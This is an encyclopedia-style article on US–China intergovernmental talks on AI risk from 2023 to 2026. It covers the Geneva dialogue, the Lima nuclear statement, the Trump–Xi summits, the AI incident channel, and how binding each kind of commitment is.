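# United States–China talks and agreements on AI risk

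## Background on the talks and the kinds of commitment they produce

The US and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence since November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, to open official talks. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments took up the subject again in 2026 under President Donald Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting was due in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

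The talks have so far produced a few statements about human control of weapons, a government forum called the AI Dialogue, and a plan for a direct line on which each government would tell the other about a serious AI incident. US documents call the forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something different, a system far more capable than any human.

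### Why these two countries

Developers in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and both governments see the field that way. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* collects their remarks from May 2026. Trump said of the competition that "mostly it is the two of us". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "the two A.I. superpowers" but added that the Chinese were substantially behind. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also spoke of two major AI powers.

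A safety rule that both countries followed would therefore cover most of the frontier. If only one followed it, the other's companies could carry on, and executives already cite this as a reason not to slow down. When Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

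### Three kinds of danger

Most public discussion focuses first on accidents, in which an AI system does serious harm that nobody intended, and loss of control, in which its operators cannot stop it. The analysts interviewed by ABC News thought an out-of-control system would in theory threaten both countries alike, but they disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic had just estimated a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years.

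Misuse is deliberate. A criminal gang might use a model to break into a bank, or a terrorist might use one to help make a weapon. The two governments' interests overlap most plainly in keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", which was Bessent's stated aim in May. But according to Geopolitechs, US officials in Geneva complained of China's own misuse of AI, so a promise to "prevent misuse" can leave unclear whose misuse the parties mean.

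Shortly before the Beijing summit, Mythos, an Anthropic model highly capable of cyberattacks, made the danger concrete for both governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype. They later began to worry that US firms would withhold such tools from China while Chinese telecom and logistics networks stayed exposed to them.

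The remaining danger is that AI could start or worsen a war between the two countries, both of which have nuclear weapons. An automated warning system might report an attack that is not happening, or software might speed up a crisis until commanders have no time to check its output. Bessent said in November that the AI Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

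These dangers are hard to tell apart. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign power grid because its instructions were faulty, the engineers who find the intrusion cannot tell whether it was an accident or an attack by a gang or an enemy state. That uncertainty is a large part of the case for a warning line.

### The ladder of instruments

Governments record what they have agreed in several kinds of document, some far more binding than others. The weakest is the **readout**, a non-binding summary of a meeting that one government writes and publishes itself. That government decides what to include, and the other side can publish a different account. Fox News (2026) reported that after the Beijing summit the White House left Taiwan out of its readout, while the Chinese government made the island central to its own. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the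 two accounts and found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. A point that appears in both readouts was probably agreed, whereas a point in only one may just be something one president said at the meeting.

**Parallel statements**, one step up, are separate texts in which the two governments use matching wording that officials agreed on beforehand. Neither side signs the other's text, but each has published the same words under its own name, which makes them awkward to deny later. Small changes in wording can reveal the bargaining. In May 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

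A **political commitment** is a promise by leaders or governments that is not legally binding and has no enforcement procedure. It is defined more by its content than its format, so it can appear in a readout, parallel statements or a signed declaration. A president can make one quickly and without legislative approval. Breaking it is not unlawful, but the injured government can protest, publish what it knows, retaliate in another area or stop keeping its own side of the bargain. Since 2023, US law has required the executive branch to report the more significant non-binding instruments to Congress, which makes them easier to find.

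The lowest level of commitment with legal force is the **executive agreement**, an international agreement that a US president concludes without the Senate's consent, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. In China, the State Council (the cabinet) or a ministry acting within its remit can conclude the equivalent. The science and technology agreement that the two countries signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024 is an example.

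The most formal kind of commitment is a **treaty**, which in US constitutional usage means an agreement approved by two-thirds of the senators voting. In practice, that takes votes from both parties. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. International law treats treaties and executive agreements alike. After a serious breach of either, the injured state may suspend or end the agreement and take proportionate countermeasures, but no international court can hear the dispute unless both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Treaties are also not permanent. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Compared with less formal commitments, treaties and executive agreements add a definite text and a legal duty, but no body to enforce them. A treaty also shows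 that a president has support beyond one party.

### Where the results on AI stand

No US–China result on AI belongs to either of the binding kinds of commitment. The most recent has the weakest written record, because it rests on one official's spoken account. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge. It says "the two sides agreed" on an action plan for the wider relationship, but it attributes to Xi alone the call for both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained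 how the pledge would work.

Evidence of what was agreed in Beijing in May 2026 comes mainly from China, whose foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the agreement in television interviews. After the 2024 Geneva talks, each side issued its own readout, but there was no joint statement or project. The Chinese record of the September 2026 talks in New York is a ministry spokesman's briefing, reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman said that a dialogue had taken place but did not say what either side had promised.

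The commitments made at Woodside and Lima are stronger. Both governments' readouts included the Woodside decision to open talks, and officials held the talks six months later. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both readouts included this point. The Lima statement is a political commitment that doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance.

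The best-documented result is a pair of parallel statements from the September 2026 talks in Washington. Item seven of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same sentences with "SI" in place of "AI". The White House also reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The two texts also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "in November" in the Chinese list and "by November" in the American one.

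Claims outside that matched core have thinner support. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together. That promise does not appear in item seven or in the fact sheet's sentences on the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese list also includes a promise of a future document, a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

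Political commitments on AI are also weak because private companies build the American frontier models, and a president's promise to Xi does not by itself bind them. Bessent said in May that everything the leading US companies were doing with the government on safety was voluntary. A promise about how developers test or release models would need either their consent or a domestic law requiring them to comply.

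### Officials, scholars and companies

An intergovernmental dialogue is a meeting of serving officials who speak for their governments. They work from instructions and can commit the state, so they say little that their superiors have not cleared. Track II dialogues are meetings of scholars and former officials. The National Committee on US–China Relations, a private American body, runs a programme of these alongside public discussions such as *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). Track II participants can explore ideas that no government is ready to endorse, but they cannot make promises on a government's behalf. Whether a statement is official depends on whom the speaker represents, so Bessent's November speech to the committee on the AI Dialogue was a statement of US policy.

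Companies can make commitments only for themselves. In the week before the Washington summit, ABC News reported, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings. OpenAI could argue for such channels, but only the two governments could set up one between themselves.

### Building confidence and limiting capability

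A **confidence-building measure** is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting either side's forces or technology. In 2014, for example, the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, which did not require either side to give up ships or exercises. The incident channel is also a confidence-building measure, as is the exchange of methods for testing models before release that Bessent expected from the AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

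A limit on capability restricts what each side may build or keep. The nuclear treaties that capped or abolished classes of missile were limits of this kind, and a ceiling on the computing power that developers may use to train a model would be one for AI. Limits need far more verification than hotlines do, because a side that cheats on a ceiling gains strength while the side that complies does not. A side that fails to use a hotline gains much less, and the other side at least knows that it received no call. Statements on human control do not fit neatly into either category, because they restrict one use of a technology but leave each country free to build as much of it as it likes. Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits either country's models, chips or computing power.

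### The bodies that take part

On the US side, the State Department and the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, led the Geneva talks. The Treasury now leads under Bessent, who also heads the trade negotiations. The Commerce Department administers the export controls on chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

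The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side in Geneva. The commerce ministry now reports on the AI talks held within the trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade team sits opposite Bessent, as it did in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) also lists US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer at the New York session. The commerce ministry calls that session the "first dialogue on AI", meaning the first within the trade consultations.

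Economic officials on both sides have thus replaced diplomats and security staff as the leads. They meet often, which keeps the subject under discussion, but their agenda also includes tariffs and chips.

### Dates

| Date | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement to open government talks |
| May 14, 2024 | Geneva | Officials of both governments | First intergovernmental dialogue |
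| November 16, 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control over nuclear weapons use |
| May 14–15, 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to launch a new dialogue |
| September 20, 2026 | New York | Bessent and He Lifeng | First AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| September 23–25, 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | AI Dialogue established; incident channel agreed |
| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Pledge on human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

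## The Geneva talks of May 2024

### What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, south of San Francisco, on November 15, 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers their agreement on AI in one sentence, which says they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to make AI safer through talks between the two governments. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the agreement in a list of areas where the presidents agreed to strengthen cooperation, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on illegal drugs.

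Both governments recorded a decision to hold talks, but only Washington specified their subject. The Chinese text does not connect AI with risk. In it, Xi names AI, along with climate change, as a newer area of common interest, and later complains that US export controls deprive the Chinese people of their right to development. Officials raised both points in Geneva six months later.

Shortly before the summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two unnamed sources for a coming pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control of nuclear warheads. Neither readout included such a pledge. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) gives good reasons to doubt the report. Neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its military use of AI, and US law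 arguably prevents a president from making such a commitment without Congress. The United States had also just cut a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own international declaration on military AI, because some of the governments it hoped would sign thought the subject needed more discussion. A year after the summit, the Lima statement addressed the nuclear half of the reported pledge in a much weaker form.

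Biden himself promised only to "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues".

### Preparing the meeting

The two governments prepared for the talks through Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi. The two men met for about 12 hours in Bangkok on January 26 and 27, 2024, and discussed subjects including the Red Sea and fentanyl. A US official told reporters afterwards that the two governments expected to hold the AI dialogue in the spring but had no date, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024). Sullivan also repeated at the meeting that the United States would keep withholding its most advanced technologies from China. On April 26, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the talks would take place "in the coming weeks", according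 to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*.

When the two governments confirmed the date, they described different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before the meeting, said officials would exchange views on how each government understands and addresses the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for export controls. Before the Woodside summit, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* had already quoted the China-watcher Bill Bishop as writing that Beijing wanted a working group on AI "to complain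 about tech controls".

American officials kept their public aims modest. The week before the talks, one told reporters that the focus was on "how both sides define risk and safety", according to The Washington Post. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) reported that US officials also suggested they would describe their own methods, which were required safety tests and voluntary commitments by leading companies.

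### The delegations

The talks took place on May 14, 2024, and lasted seven hours. About nine officials from each side met in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The rest of the team came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. Commerce was involved in both the chip controls and model testing, the latter through its AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI.

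Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation of around nine people. It also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi runs.

Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry. The Japan Times reported that both delegations nevertheless stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. Going further than that would have been difficult without the officials who run the weapons.

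### The two readouts compared

Each government published its own account of the talks. The American account is a second White House *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the official English version of the Chinese account is CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). They are about the same length and closely match in structure, so their differences are easy to see.

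| Point | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern |
| Own principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", and put people first |
| International rules | Keep building global consensus on the US principles | A global framework and standards, with the UN as "the main channel" |
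| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and repression" of China's AI sector |
| Shared conclusion | None from the meeting itself | AI brings opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| Future contact | The US affirms the need for open lines of communication | China is ready to strengthen communication, including with the US |

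The Chinese account omits the American accusation that China had misused AI, and the American account omits China's protest about export controls. The American text also records no agreement reached in Geneva. It recalls that Biden and Xi had affirmed at Woodside the need for expert talks on AI risks, but reports that in Geneva the two sides "exchanged perspectives", and then sets out US views. The Chinese text does include a joint conclusion, but it is too general to be contentious.

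The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Geopolitechs suggests surveillance, disinformation and human rights. That guess fits Chhabra's remarks the following month, when he listed China's use of AI for internal surveillance and control among his concerns. On either reading, the US complaint was about how the Chinese state uses AI at home and abroad, rather than the shared danger of a system that escapes its operators' control.

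### Diplomats facing technology officials

Yang handled relations with the United States as a whole, while Chhabra and Center worked on technology and its dangers. Geopolitechs notes that China passed over the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance, and concludes that it treated the dialogue much as it had treated climate talks, as an area of cooperation that helped to stabilise the wider relationship. In its view, the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

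According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the Chinese side, since four of its six bodies deal with science, industry, planning or the internet. But its delegation was led by an official responsible for the whole relationship with the United States. Such an official will raise the biggest grievance in that relationship, which in AI was chips. Chhabra had nothing to offer him on chips, and said in June that US measures to protect technology were "not up for pre-negotiation" (The Washington Times, 2024).

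Another drawback of treating AI talks as a central part of the relationship is that they can end when relations worsen. According to the magazine article *MAD problem*, American diplomats still complain that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

### What participants said later

The readouts give little idea of how the day went. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the US delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

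*MAD problem* gives a harsher account, from people familiar with the talks, in which the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted the controls. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Both governments recorded an exchange of views on risk. Chhabra said in June that China did not accept the US position that autonomous systems should be kept out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and The Washington Times placed that rejection at Geneva. If so, the Chinese officials at least discussed the proposal there. The milder account is more likely to be right, though the named witnesses are all American and the Chinese government has offered little beyond its readout.

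Sullivan, who did not attend, offers two explanations for the Chinese response. One is that Chinese officials "naturally view" any US proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The other is that loss of control seemed remote to Beijing because Chinese companies were applying AI in particular industries, while American companies pursued systems that could match people at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts the second explanation. He thinks Chinese developers follow the American frontier closely and trail it because they lack computing power.

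Chinese scholarship from the time gives Sullivan some support. In *中美人工智能领域合作的机遇与挑战* (on the opportunities and challenges of US–China cooperation in AI), Sun and Zhang (2024) called the Geneva meeting a key measure for maintaining communication. They listed reliable technology, avoiding discrimination by algorithms and improving people's lives as common ground. Those are reasonable subjects for a dialogue, but the American team had come to discuss extreme risks.

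### The paired UN resolutions

Relations looked better at the United Nations. On March 21, 2024, the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On July 1, it adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions passed without a vote. They are non-binding and exclude military uses.

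The first of the two resolutions passed almost eight weeks before the officials met in Geneva, so it could not have resulted from those talks. The second passed after them, but the Woodside summit is a more likely explanation for the countries' support of each other's drafts. Xi had proposed there that the two countries keep their international initiatives open to each other, and co-sponsoring a rival's draft is about the simplest way to do that. In its Geneva readout, the White House also repeated language about sustainable development and safe, secure and trustworthy systems from the US resolution that China had just supported.

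But each government had a reason to sign that had nothing to do with the other. Each draft had well over a hundred backers, many of them developing countries whose goodwill Washington and Beijing were competing for, and neither draft required its supporters to give anything up. The two governments split when a resolution dealt with weapons. Breaking Defense reported that in November 2023 the United States voted for an Austrian text on autonomous weapons and China abstained. The talks may have made it easier for each government to support the other's draft, but there isn't good evidence that they did more.

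### The second round

Sullivan discussed the subject with Wang again in Beijing in late August 2024. Zichen's *Readouts of Wang Yi* (2024) includes both governments' accounts of the talks. According to the Chinese account, the two governments agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". The White House account mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Sullivan told reporters in Beijing that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

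The Chinese readout mentioned a video call between military commanders in the same sentence as the second round of AI talks. The commanders spoke in September, but the AI officials did not meet again under Biden.

Neither government has explained why, and several causes probably worked together. Biden had fewer than five months left in office, with an election during that time, and Chinese officials had little reason to bargain with a team that might soon be gone. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang were sincere in approving the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. The two governments had also made no progress on their dispute over chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" trade, which would have relaxed chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Without that trade, the Chinese delegation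 was unlikely to get what it had come to Geneva for.

### What Geneva produced

The round produced no documents and set no date for another meeting. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called the lack of decisions expected. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, described a meeting of mid-level officials that faced low expectations and set a useful precedent.

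Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. The most likely delayed result is the nuclear commitment, which Chinese officials rejected in Geneva and Xi accepted in Lima six months later. The Geneva talks may have helped by presenting the American position to several Chinese agencies at once. But Sullivan says the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the work began before Geneva, and the one-day meeting was at most part of the reason for the agreement.

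*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, who said at the time that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue but found them uninterested. Officials of the two governments did not hold another dialogue on AI until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

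## Talks under the second Trump administration, 2025–2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for the rest of that year the two governments held no official talks on AI. His administration treated AI mainly as a contest. In February it declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, though China signed it. In July it published America's AI Action Plan, a programme for winning what the White House called a race, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

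The two governments did talk a great deal about trade. After they raised tariffs on each other above 100% in April 2025, Bessent and He Lifeng met in Geneva in May. Further rounds followed in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. The AI talks of 2026 grew out of these trade meetings and drew little on the Biden-era dialogue.

### Busan, October 2025

The Kuala Lumpur round prepared a one-year trade truce, which Trump and Xi confirmed in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. The two leaders gave AI little attention. In the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. Trump told reporters they had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. The White House's list of results covered rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and tariffs. Neither government announced talks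 on AI risk.

Scholars and former officials from both countries went further that week, in a Track II dialogue on the digital economy that ended on the day of the Busan meeting. They agreed in a consensus text, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". The idea was thus acceptable to well-connected people on both sides six months before officials took it up.

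### The Beijing summit and the "protocol"

In early May 2026, press reports named Treasury Secretary Bessent as the likely leader of new talks on AI. He already ran the negotiations with China, and the danger that had alarmed Washington that spring was partly financial. The Carnegie Endowment noted on the eve of the summit that he had warned of large-scale AI-enabled attacks on American banks and urged the financial sector to prepare.

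Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and 15. Bessent then told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol". He was describing a way of agreeing on "best practices for AI" that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is looser than the binding treaty supplement the word often means in diplomacy. Semafor reported that he also insisted the United States was "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI.

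The Chinese foreign ministry announced the dialogue on May 19. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the purpose much more broadly, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, and he did not mention non-state actors. The two Woodside readouts differed in a similar way.

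The White House published a fact sheet on the summit on May 17. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reviewed the fact sheet's announcements and found few major new deals. The White House's silence on the dialogue probably means that the two sides had settled almost nothing beyond the intention to talk. The summit achieved the "procedural breakthrough" described in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), which had discussed whether the summit could move from there to practical cooperation and have later meetings confirm the progress.

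### From Beijing to New York

In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five anonymous sources, that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September. The two governments had not yet set the dates, participants or agenda.

On September 4, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming session as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Three days later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the talks and say what China expected from them. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Phoenix Television, 2026).

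The September 20 session differed somewhat from how it had been described in advance. Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, and Bessent said they focused on trade as well as AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of trade consultations. Its spokesman, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), listed tariff reductions, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of the Kuala Lumpur truce, then announced a first AI dialogue in a single sentence. The officials may well have held a separate session on AI, but as part of a trade negotiation.

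CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the meeting "very successful". According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system at the meeting for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. That proposal is the most specific detail known of the discussions. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as a whole with the stock phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive".

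### The Washington texts

Xi arrived in Washington on September 23 for a three-day state visit. On September 24, the morning of their White House meeting, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. At the meeting, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The presidents approved further talks and a line for emergencies, but they did not agree on any limits, and neither position suggests that they were close to doing so.

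The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the Friday night after the visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed about six hours later. The table compares the fact sheet's wording, as The Korea Times quoted it, with Xinhua's English account of the same outcome.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Xinhua |
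|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | The "next exchange", by November 2026 | The "next round", in November |
| Emergencies | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
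| Terminology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Both governments wrote of a "next" meeting, which implies that they count New York as the first session of a forum they had not yet announced at the time. But one called the next meeting a "round" and the other an "exchange", a difference that became important in November. A "round" normally means a formal session between delegations, like the eight rounds of trade talks, while an "exchange" could be almost any conversation between the two governments, including one between the presidents.

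The texts also leave unclear which ministry is in charge on the Chinese side. The commerce ministry had placed the New York session under the trade consultations, but the foreign ministry has not publicly given up the subject. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry said on September 28 that China was ready to continue exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", its name for the 2024 Geneva talks. According to Xinhua, Guo also called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI and tied the talks to the wider "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

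Guo's remarks contradicted the American position. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had just written that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Officials had also disagreed in Geneva about the UN's role. The new dialogue avoids this dispute because its stated purpose is to exchange views, which doesn't require agreement on who should make the rules.

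CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) said the meeting launched the AI dialogue but left the hardest questions, including Taiwan and technology competition, unresolved.

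### "Super intelligence"

Trump began pressing to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" shortly before Xi's visit, and used the new name in his address to the UN in September. He thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The Korea Times reported that he has said all US documents will use the new name because it is "much more accurate".

There is no sign that China has adopted the American usage. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" on the day the White House announced the agreement on terminology, as did the foreign ministry two days later and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting in November. Xi may have told Trump that he did not object to the American usage, and the White House may then have recorded this as an agreement.

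The name is easy to confuse with the researchers' term "superintelligence", and journalists have already done so. The Straits Times's summary of Bessent's November speech described a dialogue on "superintelligence", which could easily lead readers to think that the two countries were negotiating about machines that surpass humanity. A similar mistake inside government would be more serious. If an ordinary coding agent broke into a foreign power grid, a duty officer who understood "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might not recognize it as one. The Chinese wording does not carry this risk, and the American wording is safe as long as everyone who uses the channel knows that SI means AI.

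### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

The two presidents met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China on November 16. Xi called for cooperation on AI two days later, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour and covered AI, Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, tariffs and American farm exports. With time for interpretation, that left only a few minutes for each subject.

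Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had discussed SI and were strongly interested in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition". Although the headline describes an agreement to establish guardrails, Trump's words support only a shared opinion that some would be good, and he named none. BigGo Finance also reported that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulation to control SI and would not allow it.

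The Chinese readout does not support the stronger version either. Xinhua quoted Xi as calling on both countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against the security risks of AI. This was his own appeal, not a joint decision, and it included nothing about guardrails or minimum standards. The public evidence from the American side consists of interviews, as it does for the pledge on military decisions. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promotes an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen.

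"Minimum guardrails" is best treated as Trump's description of a conversation, and it does not belong with the matching September texts until the Chinese government confirms the phrase or somebody defines it.

### Whether the November exchange took place

In September both governments promised to hold another meeting of the dialogue by the end of November. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to advance in Shenzhen, where he was due to travel with Trump. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still gave no date for the meeting and did not specify who would staff the incident channel.

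No public record of a separate session in November, or list of its participants, has come to light. The presidents did discuss AI on November 19. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" referred to their Shenzhen meeting, and if so, the White House kept its promise. It is harder to see a few minutes in a leaders' meeting as the "round" that China promised. According to the Chinese readout, Xi spoke of future communication on AI and did not mention any session that officials had just completed.

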